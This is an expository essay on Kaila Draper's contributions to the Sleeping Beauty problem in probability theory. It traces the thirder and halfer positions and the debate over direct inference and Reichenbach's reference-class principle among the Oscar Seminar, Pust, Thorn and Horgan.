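# Kaila Draper on objective probability and the Sleeping Beauty problem

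## The Sleeping Beauty problem and what "objective" means in it

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a puzzle about probability and rational belief. A woman takes part in an experiment in which a fair coin toss determines how many times she wakes up. When she wakes, she does not know what day it is and has to judge how likely it is that the coin landed heads. Most philosophers who write about the problem answer either 1/2 or 1/3. *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, by the philosopher Adam Elga (2000), started the modern debate. In *The Sleeping Beauty Controversy* (2017), the mathematician Peter Winkler counted about a hundred articles on the problem.

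Nearly all of those articles start from credences, which are degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Kaila Draper, a philosopher at the University of Delaware whose papers on the problem appeared under the name Kai Draper, instead starts from probabilities that resemble frequencies, such as the rate at which fair coins land heads. Draper asks what someone who takes those probabilities as basic should say about Beauty.

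### The experiment

On Sunday evening some researchers put Beauty to sleep. They have told her exactly what will happen over the next three days:

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | She wakes for a short while, then sleeps again | She sleeps all day | The experiment ends |
| Tails | She wakes for a short while, then sleeps again, and a drug erases her memory of having woken | She wakes for a short while, then sleeps again | The experiment ends |

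When Beauty wakes, she cannot tell whether it is Monday or Tuesday, because the two wakings feel the same. The question is what her credence should then be that the coin lands heads. In many versions, the researchers later tell her that it is Monday, and the same question arises again.

Versions of the problem differ on when the coin is tossed. Winkler puts the toss on Sunday. *An Objectivist Argument for Thirdism* (2008), by John Pollock and colleagues as the Oscar Seminar, puts it on Monday morning just before Beauty wakes. Joel Pust's *No Double-Halfer Embarrassment* puts it on Monday afternoon, when she is asleep again. Elga argued that the timing should make no difference to her credence, since the researchers need the result only when they decide whether to wake her on Tuesday.

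### Elga, Lewis and the double halfers

Each answer has a quick argument in its favor. On Sunday Beauty's credence in heads was 1/2, and she knew that she would wake whatever happened, so she learns nothing new when she wakes and should keep that credence. But if the researchers ran the experiment a hundred times, Beauty would wake about 150 times, and only about 50 of those wakings would follow heads, which suggests 1/3. Halfers reply that one should count tosses, not wakings, and the quick arguments don't settle which to count.

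Elga himself argues for 1/3 without relying on counting. He labels the three situations Beauty might be in on waking: H1 (heads and Monday), T1 (tails and Monday) and T2 (tails and Tuesday). Her credences in the three must add to 1, and her credence in heads equals her credence in H1.

If she learned on waking that the coin landed tails, she would know that she was in T1 or T2. These feel exactly alike to her, and the same facts about the world hold in both; they differ only in what day it is. Elga thinks that even a "highly restricted" principle of indifference would require her to give the two equal credence.

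Suppose instead that she learns it is Monday, which leaves H1 and T1. The timing of the toss does not matter, so suppose the researchers toss the coin after the Monday waking. Her credence in heads is then her credence that a fair coin not yet tossed will land heads, and Elga takes it to be obvious that this should be 1/2.

Elga needs conditionalization to work back from these suppositions to what Beauty should think when she wakes, before anyone tells her anything. Conditionalization is the rule that a person's new credence in a claim should equal her old credence in it given the evidence she has learned. If learning that the coin landed tails would leave Beauty evenly split between T1 and T2, then P(T1) = P(T2) when she wakes. If learning that it is Monday would leave her evenly split between H1 and T1, then P(H1) = P(T1). All three credences are therefore equal, and since they add up to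 1, each is 1/3.

Elga admitted that this result is strange. Beauty's credence in heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3 between Sunday and Monday, although she has learned nothing that rules out any way the world might be and the drug has not yet affected her. On his account, her position in time has become relevant to whether the coin lands heads. On waking, she has credence 2/3 that it is Monday and 1/3 that it is Tuesday. Her credence in heads is 1/2 given Monday and 0 given Tuesday, so her overall credence in heads is the weighted average, 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3.

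Philosophers call information of this sort, about who, where or when one is, "self-locating". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) introduces it with John Perry's story of following a trail of sugar round a supermarket in search of the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had known that someone was making a mess, but not that he was the one making it.

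Halfers also object that thirders violate Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which says that someone who is certain of her future credence, and expects neither new information nor a mental mishap in between, should adopt that credence now. On Sunday a thirder Beauty knows that she will have credence 1/3 on Monday, yet her credence stays at 1/2. Winkler replies that the principle fails in ordinary cases where people lose track of time. In his example, Fred lies in bed without a clock, waiting to hear whether a siren will announce a snow day at seven. His credence in a snow day starts at 1/2 and falls as the silence continues. Fred knows in advance that his credence will be lower at 6:59, but this gives him no reason to lower it now.

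David Lewis replied to Elga in 2001 that Beauty learns nothing on waking that bears on the coin, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2. Sharing the tails half evenly between the two days gives 1/2 for H1 and 1/4 each for T1 and T2. Lewis also accepted conditionalization, so when Beauty learns that it is Monday, she discards T2, which leaves a total of 3/4, and her credence in heads becomes 1/2 divided by 3/4, or 2/3. She should therefore be 2/3 confident that a fair coin will land heads, even though she knows that nobody has tossed it yet. Lewis accepted this and held that "it is Monday" is inadmissible evidence, his term for evidence that overrides the credence that the known chance would otherwise require. Winkler calls this "a hard position to maintain", understandably, since on Monday the toss has not yet influenced anything in Beauty's situation.

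Double halfers want Lewis's 1/2 on waking and Elga's 1/2 on Monday. Nick Bostrom gave an early version of the view in *Sleeping beauty and self-location* (2007). The three positions compare as follows:

| Credence in heads | Thirder | Lewisian halfer | Double halfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Sunday | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| On waking | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| After learning that it is Monday | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

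The last column looks the most natural, but it requires giving up conditionalization. If Beauty is awake and the coin lands heads, it must be Monday. So if she gives any credence to its being Tuesday, her credence in heads given Monday must be above 1/2, and if she stays at 1/2 on learning that it is Monday, she has not conditionalized. Bostrom granted that his model appears to break the rule but argued that the appearance is misleading. Joseph Halpern, another of the writers Winkler surveys, distinguishes the probability of heads given that it is Monday from the probability of heads given that Beauty *learns* that it is Monday. Winkler agrees that these can differ, but not when Beauty knows beforehand that she will learn the day.

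Michael Titelbaum found another awkward consequence in 2012. In his version, the researchers toss the coin a second time on Tuesday, with no effect on anything, and Beauty must decide on waking how confident to be that *today's* toss lands heads. A halfer who splits tails evenly must add 1/2 (it is Monday and the Monday toss lands heads) to 1/8 (it is Tuesday and the Tuesday toss lands heads), which makes 5/8. A thirder adds 1/3 to 1/6 and gets 1/2, the natural answer for a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet. Pust accepts that double halfers must go above 1/2 here but denies that this is an embarrassment for them in particular. Ackermans (2025), in *A double-halfer embarrassment*, argues that it is.

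Winkler judged in 2017 that thirders had become the dominant group. Dan Peterson agrees in *The Sleeping Beauty Problem* (2019) that most philosophers are thirders, but adds that they have not settled on the best argument for their answer.

### Objective Bayesians and objectivists

The word "objective" has two different uses in this debate. Bayesians take credences as basic. They agree that a rational person's credences obey the laws of probability, but disagree about what else rationality requires. *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017), a post on the blog M-Phi, distinguishes the camps by which further rules they accept. Under Lewis's Principal Principle, if you know the chance of an event and have no evidence that overrides it, your credence should equal that chance. Under the Principle of Indifference, someone with no evidence favouring any possibility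 should divide her credence equally among the possibilities. Radical subjective Bayesians reject both principles, moderate ones accept only the first, and objective Bayesians accept both.

If all you know about a six-sided die is that it looks symmetrical, a subjective Bayesian allows you to have credence 1/6 that it will land on six. An objective Bayesian, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains, holds that you *ought* to have that credence. The rule is objective, but the probability is still somebody's degree of belief.

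An objectivist, as the Oscar Seminar and Draper use the word, starts from probabilities that are not part of anyone's state of mind, such as the rate at which babies are girls. Credences come in later, and the objectivist has to derive the probability of a single event from general facts of this kind.

Although objective Bayesian rules are demanding, they do not settle Beauty's case without a further decision about how to apply them. If we apply indifference to the three possible wakings, each gets 1/3, so heads gets 1/3. If we first match the coin's chance and then divide tails equally between its two wakings, the credences are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Peterson notes that indifference can even seem to favour the halfer if we apply it to the two sides of the coin. Thirders answer that a finer division is better, just as a die's six faces are a better basis for judging it than the pair "above four"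 and "four or lower". But counting the faces of a fair die works because they have equal chances, and the dispute is over whether the three wakings deserve equal credence.

Elga's argument is more careful than counting three possible awakenings and giving each equal credence. He applies indifference only between T1 and T2, and he matches credence to chance only after Beauty has learned that it is Monday. Lewis gets his numbers from the same two rules, but he matches credence to chance when Beauty wakes. The Principal Principle alone does not decide between them, because it applies only when the evidence is admissible, and they disagree about which evidence is admissible. The double halfer matches credence to chance at both moments, and has to give up conditionalization to do so.

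The principle of indifference has its own problem, because it gives no definite answer until someone has chosen how to divide up the possibilities. For example, you might know only that a square's sides are between 1 and 4 centimetres long. If you treat the three one-centimetre intervals of length alike, your credence that the side is between 1 and 2 centimetres is 1/3. If you instead treat the fifteen one-square-centimetre intervals of area alike, your credence in the same claim is 3/15, or 1/5.

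In *Against Self-Location* (2024), Emily Adlam uses this difficulty to argue that indifference is not a rule of rationality for someone unsure which of several positions in the same world is hers. Her shorter *Questioning Self-Location* (2026) again uses the example of a die. If we divide the outcomes into "one" and "not one" and treat the two alike, "one" gets probability 1/2. People avoid this mistake with real dice because they know that an ordinary throw favours no face, and they can check the results. Likewise, when someone wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is, a process in her body determined when she woke. But if Beauty's coin lands tails, both wakings occur, and no process places her in one rather than the other. So, if Adlam is right, an even split between the wakings does not reflect a symmetry in any such process.

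The philosopher David Builes defends indifference in such cases by arguing that the division is already given, with one share for each position an observer might occupy. Adlam replies that one could just as well stipulate one share per face for every die, and loaded dice would show that stipulation to be wrong. This seems a fair answer to Builes. It is harder to accept her further conclusion that an uneven split between two wakings Beauty cannot tell apart would be just as rational as an even one.

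Elga's answer of 1/3 depends on indifference. Let *s* be the share of her tails credence that Beauty gives to Monday. If heads and tails are equally likely given Monday, her credence in heads on waking is *s*/(1 + *s*). An even split, with *s* = 1/2, gives 1/3. With *s* = 1/4 the answer is 1/5, and as *s* approaches 1 the answer approaches 1/2. Without indifference, the rest of Elga's argument shows only that her credence in heads should not exceed 1/2. Adlam sets Sleeping Beauty aside because it mixes uncertainty within a world with uncertainty between worlds, but she remarks in a footnote that her view seems to favour the double halfer. Her reasoning is presumably that the coin's chance settles the credences in heads and tails, and that Beauty's view of the coin should not be affected by how she divides her tails credence between the days, since that is up to her.

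### Direct inference

Objectivists hope to avoid having to choose how to divide one's credence at the start. Suppose an insurer's records show that 12 per cent of drivers under 25 make a claim in a given year. This is an indefinite probability because it concerns young drivers in general. The Oscar Seminar would write it as prob(Cx/Yx) = 0.12, where "x" does not stand for any particular driver. To set a premium for Maria, who is 22, the insurer needs a definite probability, PROB(Maria makes a claim). Direct inference derives this probability from the general figure. If Maria has made a claim by December, the definite probability rises to 1, while the indefinite probability for young drivers stays at 0.12.

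An indefinite probability can differ from the actual frequency. If someone makes a fair coin, tosses it once and melts it down, the frequency of heads is either 0 or 1, even though the probability of heads was 1/2. For this reason, many objectivists count possible tosses as well as actual ones.

Maria belongs to more than one kind, and the rates differ. Hans Reichenbach, who pioneered the theory of direct inference, proposed using the logically strongest reference property for which one knows the probability. A reference property is the kind to which one assigns the individual. "Driver under 25" is logically stronger than "driver" because any driver under 25 must also be a driver. By this rule, the insurer should use 12 per cent. "Driver under 25 who passed her test on a Thursday" is stronger still, but the insurer has no figure for it.

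Sometimes the principle yields no answer. The insurer might also know that Maria lives in a village and that 3 per cent of village drivers make a claim, but have no figure for *young* village drivers. Neither "driver under 25" nor "village driver" entails the other. Pust explains that Reichenbach held that one should not adopt any probability by direct inference in such a case. The two conflicting rates do not justify a credence, though other considerations may.

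On Sunday, Beauty's position is like the insurer's in the simplest case. She knows that the researchers will toss a fair coin and that the indefinite probability of heads for such tosses is 1/2, so she infers that the definite probability of heads for this toss is 1/2. When she wakes, she also knows that she is awake now. For an objectivist, the question is whether this extra knowledge supplies a stronger reference property with a known probability of heads, and what that probability is. The Oscar Seminar argued that it does and that the probability is 1/3. In *Even for objectivists, sleeping beauty isn't so simple* (2017), Draper concludes that the Seminar's argument is unsound, for a different reason from one Pust had given earlier. In a later paper, published online in 2019 and in print in 2021, Draper concludes that Beauty can justifiably reach 1/3 after all. Pust cites that paper as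 a recent attempt to justify 1/3 by direct inference.

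## The short objectivist argument for 1/3 and the first objection, 2008 to 2011

The Oscar Seminar had sixteen members, among them Pollock, Terry Horgan and Paul Thorn. Their argument for 1/3 fills about two pages and uses a slightly unusual version of the experiment. Beauty wakes on Tuesday even if the coin lands heads, but in that case she remembers Monday. The question is only what she should think when she wakes for what seems to be the first time. There is one such waking after heads and two after tails, as in the standard version.

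### A random moment in the experiment

The Seminar calls a single run of the experiment a scenario, and uses four pieces of notation:

| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| B(t, s) | s is a Sleeping Beauty scenario and t is a time during it |
| Toss(x, s) | x is the coin toss in s |
| H(x) | x lands heads |
| W(t, s) | Beauty woke in s within a certain short interval before t, and remembered no earlier waking in s |

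The Seminar uses t, s and x as variables for times, scenarios and tosses. It refers to particular ones with "now" for the present moment, σ for the scenario Beauty is in, and τ for the toss in that scenario.

On Sunday, Beauty knows that B(now, σ) & Toss(τ, σ). Because the coin is fair, prob(H(x) / B(t, s) & Toss(x, s)) = 1/2, and from this she concludes by direct inference that PROB(H(τ)) = 1/2.

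When she wakes, she also knows W(now, σ). The definition of W uses an interval because she can only estimate how long ago she woke. In the Seminar's example, the interval is "between 10 and 11 minutes ago", so each waking makes W true for exactly one minute, starting ten minutes after she wakes.

The Seminar supposes that a scenario lasts 72 hours, which is 4,320 minutes. If the coin lands heads, W is true during one of those minutes, so a moment taken at random has probability 1/4,320 of being one at which W is true. If the coin lands tails, there are two such minutes and the probability is 2/4,320. For an interval δ hours wide, the two probabilities are δ/72 and 2δ/72. Bayes's theorem turns these into the probability of heads given that Beauty has just woken:

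prob(H(x) / W(t, s) & B(t, s) & Toss(x, s)) = (1/2 × δ/72) / (1/2 × δ/72 + 1/2 × 2δ/72) = 1/3

Both δ and 72 cancel out, so the result does not depend on how precisely Beauty can estimate the time since she woke, or on how long a scenario lasts, provided it lasts equally long after heads and after tails.

The last step is another direct inference. The reference property on waking includes all of Sunday's reference property and adds that Beauty woke a short while ago, so it is logically stronger. Beauty should therefore use 1/3 under Reichenbach's principle, which gives PROB(H(τ)) = 1/3.

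Unlike Elga's argument, this one does not require Beauty to consider what she would think if someone told her the day or the result, or to conditionalize on anything. She makes a fresh inference from what she now knows. The argument also offers an answer to the halfer's objection that she learns nothing on waking. She knew on Sunday that she *would* wake, but W(now, σ) was false on Sunday and is true now.

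### The assumption about times

The argument assumes that every minute of a scenario counts equally. The Seminar states this assumption ("Assuming a uniform probability distribution over times") but does not defend it, and the result depends on it. If the minutes after the Tuesday waking counted only a third as much as the minutes after the Monday waking, the wakings would have weights of 1 for heads and Monday, 1 for tails and Monday, and 1/3 for tails and Tuesday. Heads would then get 1 out of 2 1/3, or 3/7. Elga's argument gives the same 3/7 if Beauty puts three quarters of her tails credence on Monday, so the uniform distribution plays the same role here as indifference did in Elga's argument.

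An objectivist has some reason to weight times equally. A minute on Tuesday is as long as a minute on Monday, and people often treat shares of time as probabilities, as when they say that a traffic light is red 40 per cent of the time. It is less clear that Beauty may treat *now* as an arbitrary moment of her scenario. Adlam objected to indifference on the ground that no process places Beauty in one waking rather than the other. No process picks out the present moment from the 72 hours either. The objectivist can answer that nobody drew Maria at random from the young drivers, yet the insurer still uses their claim rate. That seems right, but the insurer got its 12 per cent by counting claims, whereas the equal weighting of times isn't based on any count.

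### A biased coin

The Seminar also applied the argument to a coin that lands heads with probability *a*. The weights are then *a* for the single waking after heads and 2(1 − *a*) for the two wakings after tails, so the probability of heads on waking is

*a* / (*a* + 2(1 − *a*)) = *a* / (2 − *a*)

With *a* = 1/2 this is 1/3. With *a* = 2/3 it is 1/2, which matches a count of wakings, since 300 runs with such a coin would produce about 200 wakings after heads and 200 after tails. Halfers would reject 1/2 here and keep Sunday's 2/3.

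The Seminar doubted that other arguments in the literature could handle the biased coin as well, and issued this as a challenge. Elga's argument handles the biased coin easily. If Beauty learned that it was Monday, her credence in heads would be *a*, so her credences in H1 and T1 must be in the ratio *a* : 1 − *a*. By indifference, her credences in T1 and T2 are equal. The three credences are therefore in the ratio *a* : 1 − *a* : 1 − *a*, and heads again gets *a*/(2 − *a*). The formula is a useful check on the Seminar's reasoning, but it gives no reason to prefer that reasoning to Elga's.

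### Pust's objection

Joel Pust accepted the Seminar's figure of 1/3 for the reference property on waking and objected to the last step. In *Sleeping Beauty and direct inference* (2011), Pust pointed out that Beauty can make another direct inference when she wakes. She still knows that τ is the toss in σ, and

prob(H(x) / Toss(x, s)) = 1/2

This looks like the inference she made on Sunday, but it leaves out the time. Sunday's reference property, B(t, s) & Toss(x, s), relates a time, a scenario and a toss, while Toss(x, s) relates only a scenario and a toss. A property's arity is the number of things it relates.

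The difference matters because of how Pust extends Reichenbach's principle to properties that relate several things. For any particular group of things, one should use the strongest reference property that one knows that group to have. For the group of now, σ and τ, that is the property with W in it, which gives 1/3. This inference displaces Sunday's, which was about a group of the same three kinds of thing. For the pair of τ and σ, the strongest property for which Beauty knows the probability is Toss(x, s), which gives 1/2. Pust holds that neither the inference to 1/3 nor the inference to 1/2 outranks the other, because they are about groups of different sizes.

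This makes some sense. Every driver under 25 is a driver, but no triple of a time, a scenario and a toss is a pair of a toss and a scenario, so one cannot compare the two properties in quite the same way.

If Pust is right, Beauty has a reason to believe that the probability of heads is 1/3 and an equally good reason to believe that it is 1/2. Each reason rebuts the other, meaning that it supports a conflicting conclusion. Direct inference then gives her no answer, just as it gave the insurer none when Maria was both a young driver and a village driver. Pust does not conclude that she should answer 1/2. On Sunday there is no conflict, because the inference that mentions the time and the one that omits it both yield 1/2.

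### Thorn and the cinema

Paul Thorn replied in the same year in *Undercutting defeat via reference properties of differing arity* (2011). He argues that Beauty's further knowledge undercuts Pust's inference, which therefore does not rebut the Seminar's. To undercut a reason is to show that it does not support its conclusion, without necessarily giving a reason for the opposite conclusion. Pollock's example, in *Justification and Defeat*, is an object that looks red, which is a reason to think that it is red. If you learn that red lights are shining on it, and that such lights can make things of other colours look red, you should no longer rely on its look, although you have learned nothing to suggest that it is another colour. In direct inference, as Thorn uses the term, one inference undercuts another when its reference property is logically stronger.

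Thorn calls Pust's argument "a bit quick" because, although Pust's version of Reichenbach's principle does not rank a property of pairs against a property of triples, some other sound principle might. Thorn says that the theories of Pollock and of Henry Kyburg and Choh Man Teng favour the stronger property regardless of arity, although he concedes that Pollock never discusses the point. He also thinks that Pust has misjudged the idea behind Reichenbach's principle, which is that we should use as much as we can of what we know about the things in question. The Seminar's inference uses both Beauty's knowledge that τ is the toss in σ and her knowledge that she has just woken in σ, while Pust's uses only the former.

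Thorn's best argument uses an example unrelated to Sleeping Beauty. On 1 March 2011 a cinema called the Loft shows two films, a comedy and a documentary. A hundred people go, 90 to the comedy and 10 to the documentary. You hear that someone called Pat went to the Loft that day, and you know nothing about Pat's tastes. How probable is it that the film Pat saw was the documentary?

One of the two films is a documentary, so if you use the reference property "film shown at the Loft that day", the answer is 1/2. If you use the two-place property "film shown at the Loft that day to which x went", you count pairs of a film and a person who went to it. The film is the documentary in 10 of the 100 pairs, so the answer is 1/10, which is obviously right. Yet by Pust's rule the two inferences would rebut each other and leave you with no answer, because one uses a property of single films and the other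 uses a relation between a film and a person.

Thorn notes that Pust cannot get 1/10 without comparing properties of different arity by using "film to which someone went", because someone went to each film and the probability is again 1/2. Pust could instead start from Pat. Since 10 of the 100 people who went to the Loft saw the documentary, the probability that Pat saw it is 1/10. But this inference is about a person and the inference to 1/2 is about a film, so Pust's rule would not favour either one, because it ranks properties only when they belong to the same thing or group of things. The cinema case therefore seems to refute the rule, at least if conflicting inferences that the rule does not rank always defeat each other.

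Pust nevertheless repeated in a later paper, *No Double-Halfer Embarrassment*, that a property of pairs cannot be logically stronger or weaker than a property of individuals, and mentioned Thorn's reply only in a note. The paper uses this claim against Titelbaum's two-toss case. Ackermans objects that a conflict between direct inferences shows only that at least one of them is faulty.

### What "logically stronger" means

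To rank the inferences in the cinema and in Beauty's case, Thorn needs a definition of "logically stronger" that works across arities. Let R′ be a property of *n* things and R a property of *m* things, where *n* is at least as large as *m*. R′ is logically stronger than R if and only if it is a logical truth that, for all x₁, …, xₙ,

if R′(x₁, …, xₙ), then R(x₁, …, xₘ).

The variables that both properties share have to come first in the list. In the cinema example, x₁ is the film and x₂ is the person. If x₁ is a film shown at the Loft that x₂ went to, then x₁ is a film shown at the Loft, so the two-place property is stronger. For Beauty, let x₁ be the toss, x₂ the scenario and x₃ the time. If Beauty has just woken at x₃ in scenario x₂, and x₁ is the toss in x₂, then x₁ is the toss in x₂. The property that gives 1/3 is therefore stronger than Toss(x, s), and Thorn concludes that Beauty should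 disregard Pust's inference and accept 1/3.

The cinema case shows that we sometimes have to prefer a reference property of higher arity, but not that we should do so whenever Thorn's definition is met. The definition is too easily met. It counts "x is the toss in s, and t is identical with t" as stronger than "x is the toss in s", although the second clause adds no information. Horgan (2019) gave his own definition in defence of the Seminar in *Direct Inference, Reichenbach's Principle, and the Sleeping Beauty Problem*.

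Thorn later tightened his test for specificity. In *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, he requires that the stronger property entail the weaker one *and not vice versa*, which removes the empty clause about t. He admits that the new test still misses some cases. For example, it does not count "taller than Bob" as more specific than the two-place "x is taller than y", though intuitively it is. He considers this harmless, because one can always use "x is taller than y, and y is Bob" instead, which passes the test and leads to the same conclusion.

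It is also unclear how far Beauty resembles Pat. Thorn starts with Pat, and the film is whichever one Pat saw. Suppose instead that someone tosses a fair coin to pick one of the two films, then asks a member of its audience for a name, which turns out to be Pat. You again know that Pat went to this film, but the probability that it is the documentary is now 1/2, because the film was picked by a coin toss. Thorn's rule can allow for this if you know how the film was picked, since you can include that fact in a still stronger reference property. A halfer will say that Beauty is in the second situation, because a coin toss determines whether there is one waking or two, and she then finds herself at one of the resulting wakings. A thirder will answer that nobody picks out one waking after tails, since both take place, and that each should therefore count in full. The cinema case does not settle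 this, because both sides can agree about Pat.

### If neither inference outranks the other

Thorn also came to reject the rule behind Pust's conclusion, that direct inference yields nothing when two inferences conflict and neither has the stronger reference property. His example is Robert, who lives in a south-facing flat on the third floor. Of the people in south-facing flats, 60 per cent own cars, and of the people on the third floor, 40 per cent do. There is no figure for people in south-facing flats on the third floor. Thorn considers all pairs of one person from each group in which both own cars or neither does. If the two rates are r₁ and r₂, the proportion of these pairs in which both own cars is

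r₁r₂ / (r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂))

For Robert this is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.24), or 1/2. Robert belongs to both groups, so he forms such a pair with himself. Thorn therefore infers that the probability that Robert owns a car is 1/2.

When one of the two rates is 1/2, the formula returns the other, so combining Pust's 1/2 with the Seminar's 1/3 gives 1/3. If the method is sound and extends to Beauty's case, she should answer 1/3 even if Pust is right that neither inference outranks the other.

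The method is doubtful in general. For Maria, with rates of 12 per cent for young drivers and 3 per cent for village drivers, the formula gives about 0.4 per cent, far below either rate, and an insurer who set her premium on that basis would probably lose money. The formula gives such a low figure because it takes 1/2 as the neutral starting point, as if half of all drivers made a claim each year. That starting point is correct for a fair coin, so this particular fault would not count against using the formula for Beauty.

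## Draper's objection of 2017 and Horgan's reply

Draper's 2017 objection favours 1/2, but Draper had not previously argued for that answer. The abstract of *Sleeping Beauty's Evidence* (2007), as reproduced in the philosophers' directory PhilPeople, reports a "near consensus" that the answer is 1/3. In that paper, Draper examines the problems that 1/3 creates for theories of evidence and offers no new argument for it.

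A year later, Draper and Pust's *Diachronic Dutch Books and Sleeping Beauty* (2008) gave a betting argument for 1/3. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair to a person, given her credences, but that together are certain to lose her money. It is diachronic if the bookmaker offers the bets at different times. Hitchcock had already published an argument of this kind for 1/3, and Bradley and Leitgeb had criticised it. Draper and Pust reject that criticism but have their own worries about Hitchcock's argument, so they construct a new one.

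They also point out that the Lewisian halfer is easy to exploit. Suppose that on Sunday, when her credence in tails is 1/2, Beauty pays $30 for a ticket worth $60 if the coin lands tails. On Monday the researchers tell her what day it is, her credence in heads rises to 2/3, and she pays $40 for a ticket worth $60 if the coin lands heads. She has spent $70 and will get back $60 however the coin lands. She buys each ticket exactly once, so the loss does not come from betting twice after tails. A double halfer would refuse the second ticket at that price.

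Two further papers defend the idea that waking could give Beauty evidence about the coin. In *Evidence without Priors* (2010), Draper argues that a person can acquire evidence that previously had no probability for her, not even zero. Beauty's thought "I am awake now" is plausibly an example. On Sunday she could ask whether she would be awake on Tuesday, but she could not yet think of that later moment as *now*. Conditionalization requires an earlier credence, and she may not have had one for this thought.

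In *The evidential relevance of self-locating information* (2013), Draper argues that cases much less puzzling than Sleeping Beauty refute two general claims: that self-locating information can never be evidence about anything else, and that a rational person revises her other credences only by conditionalization. Winkler's example of Fred waiting for the siren gives some idea of how the first claim could fail. Fred becomes less confident of a snow day because he thinks it is getting late, and how late it is *now* is self-locating information.

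### What counts as a stronger property

Thorn had answered Pust with a definition on which a property of a toss, a scenario and a time can be logically stronger than a property of a toss and a scenario. Draper makes two complaints about this definition. The first is that it requires only that the stronger property entail the weaker one. A closed polygon has three angles if and only if it has three sides, so having three angles and having three sides would each be stronger than the other. Every property would also be stronger than itself.

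This matters because Thorn wants the direct inference that uses the stronger property to take precedence. If one direct inference used "three-sided" and another used "three-angled", each would undercut the other, even though both rest on the same information and lead to the same answer.

Draper also objects that a property can be stronger, in Thorn's sense, than a property it excludes. This can happen when the two properties differ in arity. The property that gives the Seminar its 1/3 belongs to triples, and Toss(x, s) belongs to pairs. Nothing is both a triple and a pair, so nothing can have both properties, yet the first counts as stronger than the second.

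Horgan addressed both of Draper's complaints in his defence of the Seminar's argument, published online in November 2019 and in print in 2021. He defines one property as "logically stronger" than another when the first entails the second but the second does not entail the first. This excludes Draper's polygon example, and Thorn repaired his own account in the same way. Horgan's definition also allows one property to be logically stronger than another of different arity.

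Draper's second complaint therefore still applies to Horgan's definition, but it is a minor problem. When we say that "x is a film that y went to" is stronger than "x is a film", we mean that the first description tells us everything about x that the second does and more, not that some pair of things is itself a film.

### "This time on Monday"

Draper's main objection in *Even for objectivists, sleeping beauty isn’t so simple* does not depend on arity. It starts from a case in which the researchers always wake Beauty at eight o'clock, and about ten minutes have passed since she woke. She does not know what day it is, but she can refer to a particular time as "this time on Monday", which is the present moment if today is Monday and 24 hours ago if today is Tuesday. Let *m* be this time, and let M(t) mean "t is on Monday".

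1. Beauty knows that W(m, σ) & B(m, σ) & Toss(τ, σ). The researchers wake her at eight on Monday however the coin lands, and at that point she has no earlier waking to remember.
2. She also knows that M(m).
3. Each scenario contains one Monday waking, whether the coin lands heads or tails. With δ again as the width of the interval in hours, W is true for δ of Monday's 24 hours in either case, so

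   prob(H(x) / W(t, s) & B(t, s) & Toss(x, s) & M(t)) = (1/2 × δ/24) / (1/2 × δ/24 + 1/2 × δ/24) = 1/2

4. This reference property consists of the Seminar's property with M(t) added, so it is logically stronger. By Reichenbach's principle, Beauty should use 1/2 and not 1/3.

Thorn's reply to Pust does not help against this. Thorn argued that a stronger property should be preferred even when it relates more things, but the two properties here relate the same number of things. If the stronger property should always be preferred, then Draper's should be preferred here. Horgan's definition does not help either, because Draper's property entails the Seminar's but the Seminar's does not entail Draper's, since a time on Tuesday can have the Seminar's property without having Draper's.

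The Seminar could object that the two inferences are about different triples. One is about now, σ and τ, the other is about *m*, σ and τ, and Beauty does not know whether *m* is now. Pust's version of Reichenbach's principle, which compares properties only when they belong to the same group of things, would then give neither inference priority. But the inferences would still conflict, so the Seminar would not have established 1/3.

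Draper's inference works only with Monday. Beauty cannot build a rival inference using "this time on Tuesday", because she does not know whether she has a Tuesday waking of the kind W describes.

### What "I am awake now" adds

Draper's reference property is stronger, but the inference leaves out Beauty's knowledge on Sunday that she would be awake at ten past eight on Monday. When she wakes and says that she is awake "at this time on Monday", she only repeats what she already knew, and does not rule out any result of the toss or any day.

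In the standard version of the experiment, Beauty sleeps through Tuesday if the coin lands heads, so "I am awake now" does rule out the possibility that today is Tuesday and the coin lands heads. Given the rules of the experiment, "I am awake now" entails "I am awake at this time on Monday", but the second does not entail the first, because the second is also true when Beauty is asleep on Tuesday after heads.

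A case without drugs or sleep shows how much difference this can make. A village bell rings at noon every Monday. On Tuesdays it rings at noon only in weeks when the council meets, which is half of all weeks. You are on holiday there, have lost track of the days, and think it equally likely to be Monday or Tuesday. At noon the bell rings. Before noon there were four equally likely possibilities, and you can now rule out the one in which it is Tuesday and the council is not meeting. The probability that the council is not meeting this week has therefore fallen from 1/2 to 1/3.

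Draper's reasoning can be applied to this case too. You know that the bell rings at this time on Monday. In weeks when it rings at noon on Monday, which is every week, the probability that the council does not meet is 1/2. "The bell rings at *t*, and *t* is on Monday" is logically stronger than "the bell rings at *t*", so you should stay at 1/2, as if you had heard nothing. That conclusion is clearly wrong, so anyone who accepts Reichenbach's principle needs a way to block inferences of this form, whatever they think about Beauty.

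A halfer can agree about the bell without accepting the conclusion about Beauty, because you could have noticed at noon that the bell was silent, but Beauty cannot notice that she is asleep.

### Horgan's ban on trivial clauses

Horgan blocks the inference by revising Reichenbach's principle. He argues that when we look for the strongest reference property, we should not count clauses that are trivially true of the thing in question, such as "this time on Monday is on Monday." Without that clause, Draper's property is no stronger than the Seminar's. Horgan maintains that there are good reasons for this revision apart from Sleeping Beauty.

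This has some merit. Reichenbach's principle favours stronger properties because they use more of what we know, and a clause that is true only because of the name we chose adds no knowledge. The ban also gives the right answer about the bell.

It gives the wrong answer in the cinema case, however, at least if we take it literally. Thorn introduces the film by a name that means "the film that Pat attended". To reach the correct answer of 1/10, he uses the clause that Pat went to this film, which the name makes trivially true. If we strike out that clause, we are left only with the fact that the film was showing at the Loft, and the probability that it is the documentary goes back up to 1/2. Horgan could answer that it is not trivial that Pat went to the Loft at all, and that the clause stands in for this information. But then a clause can be trivially true of a thing under one name and still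 carry information we need, so the ban has to be more subtle than it looks.

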